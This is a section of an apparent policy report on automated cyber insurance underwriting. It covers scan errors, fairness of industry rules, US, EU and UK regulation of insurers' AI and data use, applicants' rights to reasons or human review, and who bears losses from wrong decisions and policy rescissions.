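A small firm's website often sits on a server that many other businesses use. In Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers "missing" key nuances in their underwriting strategies*, Suhs, who launched the incident response service Concierge Cyber, says this is probably true of Concierge Cyber's own site. A scan of the site would reveal nothing about the company's financial data, customer records or shared files, which are in the cloud. A scan could therefore lower such a firm's score because of another business's flaw, or give it a good score that is weak evidence of its own security.

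CRC Specialty's *Cyber Loss Control* (2022), an article from a wholesale insurance broker, reports that clients sometimes dispute a scan's findings or discover that the insurer scanned the wrong web address. The underwriter may then have to redo the assessment. The article doesn't say how often this happens or whether it happens more to firms on shared hosting. It is reasonable to infer that those firms bear a heavier burden, because linking a rented server to the right customer is hard.

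When a firm has little web presence, an engine has so little to scan that it can hardly distinguish a careful firm from a careless one. Statistical models could make this worse. Sarabi and colleagues trained their website model on breach victims of all kinds but used popular websites as the comparison group, so the model could have learned to treat the traits of obscure websites as signs of risk. Nobody appears to have measured whether firms with small websites get worse terms than their claims justify.

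### Location and customer reviews

Guo and colleagues found that customer review scores and location were among the most informative business characteristics they tested. This gives only limited support for using them in underwriting, because the data appears to include a company only in years when it had at least one recorded incident. If so, the data can show that reviews help predict the type or number of incidents a firm had, but not that badly reviewed firms are more likely to have one. Guo and colleagues also warn that their measures of importance don't establish causes.

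Some of the influential characteristics look like stand-ins for something else. One was whether the firm's address was on a "Street" rather than an avenue or a road. Another was the part of the country, which Guo and colleagues suggest may matter because some states have stricter laws on reporting incidents. A model trained on such data could rate a firm as riskier because its state's reporting laws make more breaches public.

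A count of negative keywords was also influential. Guo and colleagues interpret it as bad publicity about the firm, but their appendix lists it among measures of nearby businesses and the neighbourhood. If the appendix is right, a shop could get a worse rating because of its neighbours. The Academy warns that geography can stand in for race or income, and neighbourhood measures could obviously do this. The data also includes whether women own the business. That field was not among the most influential, but other characteristics could carry the same information even if it were deleted.

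Reviews could also introduce bias if customers rate businesses lower because of who owns them. The study didn't test for this, compare results by owners' race or sex, or examine whether any insurer uses these characteristics. Harm from reviews or neighbourhood data is therefore only a possibility in cyber insurance.

### When is a blanket industry rule fair?

The only documented unequal treatment is based on applicants' industry codes. Cowbell's 2024 rules for Prime 100 gave educational and public bodies a lower maximum limit and a higher minimum retention than most other applicants.

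| Applicant | Lowest retention |
|---|---|
| Accountant, $1 million revenue | $2,500 |
| Wholesaler, $80 million revenue | $10,000 |
| Driving school, $1 million revenue | $25,000 |

If each had a $20,000 loss, the driving school would pay all of it and the accountant would pay $2,500. Whether this is unfair depends on how much schools and public bodies cost to insure, and Cowbell's instructions include no loss data.

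The rule has a reasonable actuarial basis. Industry alone predicted incidents well in Sarabi and colleagues' study, and schools and universities made up a large share of the victims, though public bodies may simply disclose more incidents. An insurer with few school claims can't reliably estimate how much a particular control reduces a school's risk. A high retention leaves small losses with the school, and a low limit caps what the insurer pays on large ones. A fixed rule also treats all schools alike. The Academy notes that when underwriters adjust commercial prices for qualities such as staff training, they may do so inconsistently and let their own biases affect the price.

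The main objection is that a well-secured school can't earn better terms. Cowbell's list of adjustments has no exception for good security. Suppose schools have an average claim rate of 3%, twice that of other firms, but the third with strong security have a rate of only 1%. Those schools are safer than the average accountant, yet their minimum retention is ten times as high.

If the insurer can't tell the two kinds of school apart, the average is the best it can do. But Cowbell scans its applicants and asks them about security. If the scan results and answers predict schools' claims, Cowbell is ignoring evidence it already has. If they don't, Cowbell could still let a school submit other proof, such as a record of a successful backup restore. The rule would be much easier to defend if such proof could change the result, but in 2024 Prime 100 had no underwriter to read it.

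An industry rule can also affect protected groups. If women own a larger share of tutoring firms than of wholesalers, for example, the $25,000 retention would fall more heavily on women. That would be a disproportionate impact under the Academy's definition, even if schools' losses fully justified the retention.

### What US discrimination law covers

States write most of the relevant law, and NAIC (2020) publishes a model Unfair Trade Practices Act for them to adopt. One clause prohibits insurers from refusing or limiting property or casualty cover solely because of a risk's location, unless sound underwriting and actuarial principles support the decision. This clause protects "individuals or risks", so it can apply to a company. The health insurance clause, which Foley & Lardner's *What Is a Policy Under Unfair Trade Practices Laws* (2021) quotes alongside it, mentions only individuals.

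State versions differ. Wyoming's also covers higher deductibles and applies whether the insurer acts directly or indirectly, according to the Wyoming Administrative Code's *Unfair Discrimination*. A Georgia provision in NAIC's *Prohibitions Against Redlining and Other Geographic Discrimination* covers only residential property, so it wouldn't help a cyber applicant.

These clauses would give the driving school little protection. Its industry code is not a location, and the model act's comparison covers only risks "of the same class and of essentially the same hazard", so an insurer would argue that schools are a separate class.

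Colorado's SB 21-169, a 2021 law codified as *Section 10-3-1104.9* of the Colorado Revised Statutes, bans unfair discrimination based on race, sex, disability and other characteristics in any insurance practice, including underwriting. The law's definition of unfair discrimination includes the use of outside data and models that correlate with one of these characteristics and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people who share it, beyond what losses and underwriting costs reasonably explain. The insurer need not have intended the result.

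The law exempts insurers that issue commercial policies, unless the annual premium is $10,000 or less and the policy is either a commercial general liability policy or a business owners' policy, which packages several covers for small firms. A cyber endorsement on such a policy is part of that policy, so the law most likely covers how the insurer underwrites the endorsement, although the text doesn't mention cyber.

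This could matter for many small firms. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* cites an average endorsement price of $151 from the rating agency AM Best, compared with the roughly $80 implied by NAIC's data. At either price, adding cyber cover would rarely push a small firm's policy above $10,000.

A separate cyber policy is probably exempt. The exception refers to "insurers that issue" the small policies, so one could argue that an insurer selling both those and separate cyber policies must follow the law for its cyber policies too. But that reading would remove most of the exemption for any insurer with small-business customers.

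Even where the law applies, its practical effect on cyber endorsements is limited. Its specific ban on discriminatory use of outside data and models takes effect through separate rules for each type of insurance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers life insurance, private passenger car insurance and health benefit plans, but not business policies. The general ban on discrimination doesn't depend on such rules, but it doesn't specify whose race or sex counts when a company has several owners. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), refers to "an individual's race".

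### How an insurer could test its engine

To check for unfair treatment, an insurer can start with groups it can already identify, such as firms on shared hosting, schools, or applicants in particular ZIP codes. It should count declines, referrals and reduced terms in each group, comparing firms of similar size and industry unless it is testing for differences between industries. The Academy treats a difference in outcomes as a reason to investigate, not as proof of bias.

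The next step is for a specialist to check whether the findings were true for a random sample of applicants from each group, including those the engine declined. If the engine makes false findings against 5% of one group and 10% of another, sampling about 430 applicants from each would give the insurer an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The specialist would need to examine only the sampled applicants with findings.

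The insurer can then compare claim rates between groups of firms with the same score. If the rate is 3% in one group and 2% in the other, the score overstates the second group's risk. This comparison takes far more data because claims are rare. To have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference, the insurer would need to follow about 3,800 firms with similar scores in each group for a year.

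Differences in policy terms can distort a comparison of claims between groups. A school with a $25,000 retention has no reason to claim for a $15,000 loss, while an accountant with a $2,500 retention does. Schools would then look safer than they are, unless the insurer counted only losses above $25,000 for both groups.

The lack of claims data on declined applicants is a bigger problem. Without it, an engine could pass the equal-scores test even if it declines sound firms because of their neighbours' servers. Checking the findings on declined firms would reveal this mistake.

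Testing for discrimination by race or sex also requires data on owners. Colorado's law doesn't require insurers to collect it, and the Academy calls missing data a central difficulty in detecting bias. An insurer could buy ownership data or estimate owners' characteristics from names and addresses, but errors in either could hide a real difference or create a false one. Some applicants also fit no group, such as a public school, which has no owners, or a firm that may have four owners with different backgrounds.

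### Do applicants get usable reasons for a decline?

To correct a mistake, an applicant needs to know which system the insurer objected to and how the insurer linked it to the firm. CRC reported in 2022 that some insurers didn't release their scan findings, particularly to clients who didn't buy a policy, so a client might not know why an insurer had declined to quote. One insurer could reject a firm over vulnerabilities that another never mentioned. Clients who asked to discuss technical problems with an insurer's risk engineers rarely got the chance. By contrast, Cowbell's UK system gives the broker a reason for a decline.

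The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to declination, cancellation, or nonrenewal of insurance policies*, in force since January 1, 2026, requires insurers to give written reasons for a decline without waiting for a request. For commercial insurance, the insurer sends the notice to the applicant's agent, who must tell the applicant and make the notice available. The Texas Insurance Code's *Written Statement of Reasons for Declination, Cancellation, or Nonrenewal* requires the insurer to state the precise incident, circumstance or risk factor and the source of the information. A notice that said only "security score too low" would probably not be enough, but one that named the unpatched server and the scan that found it would let the firm check the finding.

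However, the law may not apply to most cyber policies. The Texas Insurance Code's *§ 551.051. Definitions* limits the part on liability and commercial property insurance to admitted insurers. AM Best's figures show that surplus lines carriers, which are not admitted, write nearly two thirds of US cyber premium. The definitions also don't name cyber among the liability lines, though they include commercial packages, to which an insurer might attach a cyber endorsement.

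The duty also applies only when an insurer declines a "completed and submitted application". If an engine rules out a product before the broker has answered the security questions, the insurer may never receive a completed application. An insurer that quotes a school a $1 million limit instead of $3 million hasn't declined the school's application, so the school has no right under this law to an explanation.

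Texas also plans to publish insurers' reasons by ZIP code, which could help outsiders look for geographic patterns. For commercial insurance, the Texas Department of Insurance's proposed *28 TAC §5.9501* would add counts of declined applications and mark reasons that rely on third-party information. The published summary can't identify insurers, so outsiders couldn't use it to link a pattern to a particular underwriting engine. Cyber insurance may also be left out at first, because the department's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0008-25* (2025) defers types of insurance for which the department collects no statistics.

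## What do regulators require of insurers that automate these decisions?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, an insurer can generally decline a company's cyber application without anyone reading it. Regulators look at how the insurer governs and tests its underwriting engine and supervises its suppliers. The clearest rights to a human review come from EU and UK data protection law, which protects individuals, including sole traders, but not companies.

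In the US, each state may adopt, change or ignore the model texts that NAIC publishes.

### The NAIC model bulletin

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023 (NAIC, 2023). A state that issues the bulletin explains how it will apply existing insurance law and creates no new prohibitions. Whatever tools insurers use, their decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory." For scans, the accuracy requirement matters most, because if an engine declines a firm over a server that belongs to someone else, the decision is inaccurate even if it discriminates against no one.

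By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC's list (2026). Only Hawaii had adopted it since March 2025. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance, and Florida isn't on the list, so none of the four most populous states has adopted the bulletin.

The NAIC bulletin most likely covers cyber policies from admitted carriers. NAIC expects insurers to have a written program for any AI system that makes or supports decisions about regulated insurance practices, including underwriting, and the bulletin makes no exception for commercial policies. It is slightly unclear how far the bulletin protects business customers, because it covers decisions that affect "consumers" but doesn't define the word, and an insurer could argue that a company isn't one.

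Under that program, senior managers who answer to the board are responsible for the insurer's AI systems. The insurer keeps an inventory of its models, documents how it built them, and retests them as conditions change. One suggested test compares a model's results with expert review, much like a random audit of cases the engine would pass. The program should also cover how long the insurer keeps records, but the bulletin sets no minimum.

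The bulletin does not require a person to make or review decisions. How much people are involved is one of five factors that determine how strict an insurer's controls should be, so an engine that declines applicants by itself needs stronger controls than one that makes recommendations to an underwriter. But the insurer makes that assessment itself. It could reasonably conclude that a small firm can get a cyber quote elsewhere and suffers little harm from a decline, and choose light controls.

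States enforce the bulletin through the laws it is based on. A department can open a market conduct examination (a review of how an insurer treats its customers) and penalise any breach of those laws. An insurer without a written program can use other means to show that it complies. In May 2025, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* reported no sign of significant enforcement.

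*Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a proposal that would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions. This requirement would matter more for a system of AI agents, such as Cowbell's OMNI, than for a list of fixed rules.

### How examiners would check human review

NAIC has also drafted optional questionnaires for examiners, called the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. The August 2026 draft covers all lines of business and treats decisions on eligibility for cover as directly affecting consumers. It has four parts: a count of the insurer's AI systems, questions about governance, details of high-risk models, and the data those models use.

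Several questions apply well to an underwriting engine. The insurer has to disclose whether a person is involved, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. For a high-risk model, it also has to give the date of the last test and say whether it can modify the model. The list of data types is less suitable because it includes aerial images, driving behaviour and medical records but not security scans, which an examiner would have to add under "other".

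Twelve states tested the questionnaires from March to September 2026. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists them, including California, Colorado, Florida and Louisiana. None of these four had adopted the bulletin, so an examiner can ask about AI under a state's ordinary powers. Participation was voluntary because NAIC has no authority to require it, Pennsylvania's commissioner said at a meeting minuted by NAIC (2025). At the same meeting, a trade association representative said insurers were united in seeing no need for a model law on AI.

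A later draft, version 7.0, gives examiners three things to consider about human review, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026):

- whether the reviewer has real authority to change a decision, and whether overrides happen and leave a record
- whether the reviewer is qualified to judge the tool's performance
- whether the insurer can show that the process works, for example through its override and escalation rates

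The first two address problems that loan officers had in the lending studies. The third is weaker because an override rate doesn't show whether reviewers correct mistakes or create them. An examiner would learn more from a sample of overrides, with evidence of which decision was right.

Regulators care about human review for reasons besides accuracy. According to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), Florida's commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, described a health insurer whose almost fully automated claims process produced better results than its usual one. He said most people he had discussed such cases with still preferred substantial human involvement, even if the results were poorer.

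Version 7.0 also lets examiners leave out generalized linear models, rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight. These categories cover much of what cyber insurers are known to use, including the kind of model Coalition filed in Florida and Cowbell's list of rules. The reasoning works for prices that an insurer has filed, but less well for rules for declining or referring applicants, because those rules may not be in the filing.

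Another new question is which changes to a model lead the insurer to test it again. This would be useful to ask Mosaic, which can change its rules within days.

The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at NAIC's meeting on November 14–17, 2026. Legal 500's article, dated the day after the meeting ended, describes adoption as still planned. Even after adoption, each examiner would choose whether to use the questionnaires.

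### Responsibility for MGAs and scan vendors

An insurer can't pass its legal duties to a vendor. Under the bulletin, it should investigate a vendor before relying on the vendor's data or models. Where "appropriate and available", its contract with the vendor should give it audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. The qualification matters because a small insurer may have little power to demand an audit of a large rating company. An examiner can ask for the contract, the insurer's checks on the vendor and any test results.

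The August draft of the questionnaires asks how insurers oversee AI systems used by MGAs. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* points out that the questionnaires could regulate MGAs indirectly. Many states also have a law based on an older NAIC model act, which treats an MGA's acts as the carrier's and requires the carrier to review the MGA's underwriting on site at least twice a year. That act defines an MGA partly by premium volume, and some firms that call themselves MGAs may not meet the definition.

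Version 7.0 adds a question about how the insurer learns of important changes to a vendor's model. For example, if a scan vendor changes how it links internet addresses to companies, the engine might start declining different firms the next day, even though nobody at the MGA or the carrier has changed a rule.

A presentation at NAIC's August meeting listed five considerations for judging how risky a use of AI is, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance*. They include how much autonomy the system has, how quickly its behaviour can change, and whether the insurer can test, challenge and override a third party's system. An engine that automatically declines applicants because of an outside scan would rate as risky for its autonomy and its dependence on a third party. Another consideration is whether the insurer can reconstruct a decision,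 which is easier if it keeps every input and output, as Coalition does.

Regulators may also start to supervise vendors directly. NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) is intended to give regulators access to data and models that directly affect consumers. According to minutes from NAIC (2025), the framework was meant to apply to all lines of business when the drafting group presented it in December 2025. It would require certain vendors to register, though by March 2026 the working group was considering narrower requirements, according to Foley's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*.

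By August, the draft covered pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, a category that includes cyber. It drew 11 comment letters. Some commenters objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they can't control, presumably because the insurer decides how to use a score. Others doubted that states would keep vendors' filings confidential, or argued that the framework duplicated existing oversight. The working group hoped to have the draft ready for possible adoption in November. Until states put such a framework into effect, a regulator who wants to know how a scan works will usually have to ask the insurer, even though the insurer may not know.

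### New York's circular letter

New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. The letter covers the use of AI systems and "external consumer data" in underwriting and pricing by insurers authorised in the state, and it isn't limited to personal insurance. Its definition of external consumer data is broad enough that it could include a scan of a business, although much of the letter is about discrimination against individuals.

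The department is stricter about vendors than the NAIC. An insurer may not rely on a vendor's assurance that a tool doesn't discriminate, or use the secrecy of a vendor's algorithm to excuse a vague explanation for an adverse decision. The department expects the insurer's explanation to include the information behind the decision and its source. It also expects insurers to disclose their use of AI and outside data, and to let applicants ask which data led to the decision.

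It is unclear whether a cyber applicant can rely on this part of the letter, because the letter interprets existing laws, some of which protect only particular kinds of applicant. If so, the applicant could learn which server caused a decline. The department enforces the letter through its examinations and its powers under those laws. Like the NAIC, the department does not require a person to approve each decision.

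### Federal moves against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Levy (2026) reports in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months later, states were still increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, starting in January, which made a broad federal ban on state rules less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state AI laws that are less strict.

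The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 also protects state insurance rules. Under the act, a federal law generally doesn't override a state law that regulates insurance unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. A general federal AI law that didn't mention insurance might therefore leave the bulletin and New York's letter in place.

### Why surplus lines policies get less scrutiny

Most of the rules above don't fit surplus lines carriers well, even though these carriers write most US cyber premium. NAIC addresses its bulletin to insurers that hold a certificate of authority, or licence to do business, in the state. A surplus lines carrier has no such licence where it sells the policy. New York's letter has the same gap because it is addressed to authorised insurers.

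The carrier still needs a licence somewhere. Suppose a carrier based in Delaware sells a surplus lines cyber policy to a firm in Florida. Delaware has adopted the bulletin and can examine the carrier's finances and management, including its AI program. But the part of the bulletin about examinations concerns an insurer's conduct "in the state", and the firm that received the decision is in Florida.

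Florida regulates the sale mainly through the surplus lines broker, who needs a Florida licence. Under a 2010 federal law, only the policyholder's home state may regulate how a broker places surplus lines cover. States typically check that the carrier is eligible, that the broker pays the tax and, often, that the broker first looked for cover from admitted insurers. These checks would not reveal whether the engine had misread a scan. The state's general laws on unfair practices may still apply to the carrier, depending on their wording.

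A surplus lines carrier doesn't usually file its rates or policy forms for approval, so a regulator has to ask which factors its underwriting engine uses. The main reason for leaving simple models out of the questionnaires therefore doesn't apply to these carriers. An examiner who excluded a carrier's rules and linear models might never see them.

One argument for supervising surplus lines carriers more lightly is that they exist to cover risks that admitted insurers avoid, and changing rates quickly helps them do that. The argument is stronger when the buyer is a large company with its own risk manager than when it is a small firm whose broker obtained an automatic surplus lines quote.

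### The European Union

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems classed as high-risk. In insurance, these are only the systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Cyber underwriting systems are outside this class because cyber is neither life nor health insurance, and usually also because the applicant is a company. The Act's detailed requirements for human oversight and its right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions therefore don't apply to them.

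The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, published an opinion in August 2025 on AI systems outside the high-risk class. It applies to all kinds of insurance and customers, so it includes commercial cyber. EIOPA asks insurers to assess the risk of each system and choose controls to match. The controls cover data quality, records, explanations, human oversight, accuracy and security. Insurers have to make particular people responsible for oversight and train them, but those people needn't review every decision.

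EIOPA's opinion interprets existing law, mainly Solvency II, which governs how insurers manage themselves and how much capital they hold. EIOPA addressed the opinion to national supervisors, who enforce that law. An engine that only applies rules written by people might not count as AI under the EU AI Act's definition, which EIOPA also uses, but Solvency II's general governance requirements would still cover it.

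Solvency II also keeps an insurer fully responsible for work it outsources, and EIOPA's guidelines apply the outsourcing rules to intermediaries with authority to underwrite. The insurer must ensure that its supervisor can get the intermediary's data. A separate law on digital resilience, DORA, sets terms for insurers' contracts with technology suppliers, which most likely include companies that provide continuous scans.

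In an April 2026 letter, EIOPA warned that the AI Act could overlap with Solvency II, DORA and the Insurance Distribution Directive, according to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026). It also warned that supervision could be inconsistent if countries give AI Act duties to authorities other than their existing insurance supervisors. These concerns matter less for cyber underwriting than for life and health insurance, where the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

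### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to giving applicants a right to human review. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation may make such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

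The GDPR protects natural persons, so a limited company can't use Article 22, but a sole trader can because they and their business are legally the same person. They would still have to show that the decision had a significant effect on them. Being declined for cyber cover might qualify if, for example, a client required the cover, but a higher retention on an otherwise ordinary quote probably wouldn't.

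Two rulings from the EU's Court of Justice could help a sole trader. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a security rating company whose score largely determines whether an insurer offers cover. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

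A company's application can involve personal data. If the engine searches breach databases for employees' passwords, the GDPR covers that search, and each employee can ask what data the insurer holds about them. But a decision to decline the application concerns the company, so the employees can't use Article 22 to have a person reconsider it.

Data protection authorities enforce these rules with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the current wording, an insurer that could afford a human reviewer has a weaker case for relying on the contract exception.

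### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers and brokers treat customers, applies its existing rules to AI instead of writing separate ones. Those existing rules include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The duty also covers many business policyholders, but not those buying cover for what the rules call large risks, a group that would rarely include a 20-person company.

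The FCA's rules don't require a person to review a declined application. They make named senior managers accountable for their areas of the business, including the automated underwriting system. The insurer also stays responsible for functions it outsources. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach as too passive and urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI.

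The UK has loosened its data protection rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes took effect in February 2026, an organisation no longer needs one of the GDPR's three justifications unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. It must still tell the person about a significant automated decision, let them comment on or contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so it would still count if an underwriter just clicked to accept the engine's output. As in the EU, these safeguards apply to sole traders but not to companies.

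### One declined company in each jurisdiction

Suppose an MGA's engine automatically declines a 20-person architecture firm with annual revenue of 3 million in its local currency because a vendor's scan found an unpatched server. The firm stopped renting that server last year, and another business now uses the address.

An examiner in any of the three jurisdictions could ask the carrier for much the same evidence. The most useful would be the rule that caused the decline, the date of the scan, the record linking the server to the firm, and any tests of how often such links are wrong. The examiner could also ask for the contracts with the MGA and the vendor, and for the number of similar declines that a person later reversed. If the carrier can't produce the record linking the server to the firm because the vendor keeps it secret, this suggests the carrier has delegated a decision it can't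 check.

The firm itself can demand much less.

| Jurisdiction | Who could examine the decision | What the firm could demand |
|---|---|---|
| US, admitted carrier | The insurance department of the firm's state | Written reasons in Texas, if the law covers the policy; possibly the data and its source in New York; elsewhere, usually only a complaint to the department |
| US, surplus lines carrier | The carrier's home state for the carrier; the firm's state mainly for the broker | A complaint to the department, but generally no written reasons |
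| EU | The national insurance supervisor | A reply to a complaint |
| UK | The FCA, which can also order a report from an outside expert | A reply to a complaint, then a free review by the Financial Ombudsman Service |

The EU's directive on selling insurance requires countries to have a complaints procedure in which every complaint gets a reply, but the reply needn't include the scan. The UK ombudsman accepts complaints from businesses with turnover below £6.5 million and fewer than 50 employees, so the architects would qualify. It can consider whether the insurer treated them fairly, but it generally lets insurers decide which risks to accept. The firm's best argument would therefore be that the insurer got a fact wrong, rather than that its rule was too strict.

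None of these routes is fast, so if the firm's current policy ends next week, it would do better to send its hosting records to the MGA through its broker and apply to other insurers. Private law determines whether the firm can recover its losses from the insurer.

If the architect were a sole trader in the EU or the UK, and the decline had a significant effect, the insurer would have to provide human intervention on request. The architect could then show the reviewer that the server belongs to someone else. The reviewer could still decline the application for another reason, because the law guarantees only a proper reconsideration.

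A sole trader in the US has little more legal protection here than a company does. The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles people to notice when a report from an outside agency counts against them, but it covers insurance only if the policy is for personal, family or household purposes. It would not cover a cyber policy for an architect's business.

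## Who bears the loss when an automated decision was wrong?

The carrier bears the loss when an underwriting engine accepts a firm it should have declined. If the engine declines a sound firm, that firm goes without cover and pays for its own losses. Either one can try to recover the money from a broker, an MGA or a scan vendor, but success depends largely on the contracts between them. If the firm gave a false answer on its application, the carrier may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as if it had never existed, and leave the firm to bear the loss.

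### A bad risk accepted

Suppose a scan misses an exposed remote desktop, the engine issues a policy with a $10,000 retention, and the firm suffers a $142,000 ransomware loss. If the firm answered every question truthfully, the carrier owes $132,000, however poor the scan was. If a reinsurance treaty covers half of every loss, the reinsurer pays $66,000 of that. A reinsurer generally can't refuse to pay just because the carrier underwrote badly, but it can if the policy fell outside the treaty's terms.

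The carrier can pursue its MGA if the engine broke their agreement, for example by binding a limit above the MGA's authority. It has a much weaker case if the engine correctly applied rules the carrier had approved. The MGA may have errors and omissions insurance for such claims. Amrish Singh, whose company Liberate sells AI agents to insurers, argues that a company's AI works on its behalf, so the AI's mistakes are part of the company's errors and omissions risk. Singh was discussing an airline whose automated email gave a passenger conflicting flight details. Hinton (2026), in *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*, considers it unsettled who pays when AI gets insurance coverage wrong.

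A carrier's claim against the scan vendor depends on their contract, which outsiders rarely see. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at the fees the customer paid. The carrier would also have to prove that a correct scan would have changed the decision.

Policyholders with unpaid claims sometimes sue the MGA along with the carrier. In August 2025, a federal judge let a law firm continue its suit against both the MGA, Cowbell, and the carrier, Spinnaker (Bloomberg Law, *Connelly Law Advances Suit Over Data Breach Coverage Denial*, 2025). Hackers had tricked the firm into wiring $1.5 million, and it wanted the policy's full $1 million limit. In March 2026, another federal court dismissed a different law firm's suit over a $158,425 transfer. The policy covered fraud by someone posing as an existing client or supplier, but the person the fraudster impersonated had never been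 a client (Simpson Thacher, *No Coverage Under Cyber Policy For Law Firm Defrauded By Imposter*, 2026). The firm also lacked sufficient grounds to sue Cowbell (Bloomberg Law, *Cyber Insurer Beats Law Firm on Coverage for Imposter Email Scam*, 2026). Neither dispute was about an underwriting mistake, but the first shows that an MGA may have to defend a claim alongside the carrier.

### A good risk declined or overcharged

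A declined applicant has no insurance contract to sue on. Its loss depends on whether it is attacked before it finds other cover. For a firm with a 1.5% annual chance of a $142,000 loss, a week without cover costs about $41 on average, but an attack during that week would cost it the full $142,000.

Insurers are generally free to choose their risks, so the firm would need to rely on a specific statute or show that someone owed it a duty of care. Its most realistic claim is probably against the broker, for instance if the broker entered the wrong domain name or failed to pass on a finding that the firm could have corrected. A claim against the scan vendor would be harder because the firm would have to prove that the vendor owed it a duty, that the report was wrong, and that the report caused the insurer to decline coverage. It may not have the evidence for any of these.

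An overcharged firm has a policy, but it agreed to the price. A 25% overcharge on a $2,300 premium is $575, too little to justify a lawsuit. Disputing the finding before the policy is bound is much cheaper than suing afterward.

### A false answer accepted without a check

To rescind a policy, an insurer typically has to show that the applicant made a false statement, that the statement was material, and that the insurer relied on it. In California, a statement is material if the truth would have affected the decision to grant the policy, and an innocent mistake can be enough to rescind, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Bhakta v. Hartford Life and Annuity Insurance Company* (2016).

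After rescission, the insurer normally returns the premium and owes nothing for any loss, even one unrelated to the false answer. In the ransomware example, it would give back about $2,300 and avoid paying $132,000. An insurer therefore has a financial reason to accept answers quickly and check them only after a large claim.

The best-known cyber example is Travelers' 2022 suit against International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. According to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, ICS had answered yes when Travelers asked whether it required MFA "for administrative or privileged access". Its chief executive also had to sign a separate MFA attestation, JD Supra (2022) reports. ICS had disclosed a December 2020 ransomware attack, in which hackers used an administrator's password, and said it had since improved its security.

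The policy, which Reed Smith (2022) puts at $1 million, started on April 4, 2022. In May, ICS suffered another ransomware attack. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used MFA to protect only its firewall, not its servers. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy and declare that it had no duty to pay or defend any claim, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

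The two companies settled the case seven weeks later. They agreed that the policy was void from the start and covered no past, present or future claims, and each paid its own costs (Insurance Journal, 2022). The court never had to decide a contested question, although National Law Review's *The Tightening Gate*, a September 2026 overview, presents the rescission as the court's finding of a material misrepresentation. ICS could have argued that the MFA question was unclear, since administrators also log in to firewalls. Taft thought Travelers might have had difficulty winning, and Mondaq's *Filling Out A Cyber Insurance Policy Application* notes that an answer to an ambiguous question can't support a misrepresentation claim.

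In an earlier case, the insurer Columbia sought to void Cottage Health's cyber policy, alleging that Cottage Health had misrepresented how it changed factory settings, installed patches and checked a vendor's security. Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage* reports Columbia's argument that, under the policy's wording, a negligent misstatement was enough. This dispute was closer than the Travelers case to the problem automation creates, because an outside scan might have revealed some unpatched systems.

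It is hard to tell how often cyber insurers rescind policies. National Law Review cites NAIC data showing that about three quarters of the roughly 38,500 cyber claims closed in 2024 closed without payment. But a claim can close without payment because the loss was smaller than the retention, so the figure doesn't measure rescission.

### Can a short form protect the applicant?

An applicant that answers only two questions has fewer chances to give a false answer, but an insurer can sometimes rescind a policy over a fact it never asked about. In October 2026, a California appeal court let an insurer do this with an aircraft policy because one owner had paid for the jet with embezzled money. Legal 500's *California Court Allows Insurer To Rescind Policy* (2026) explains that applicants in California must disclose material facts they know if the insurer has no means of discovering them.

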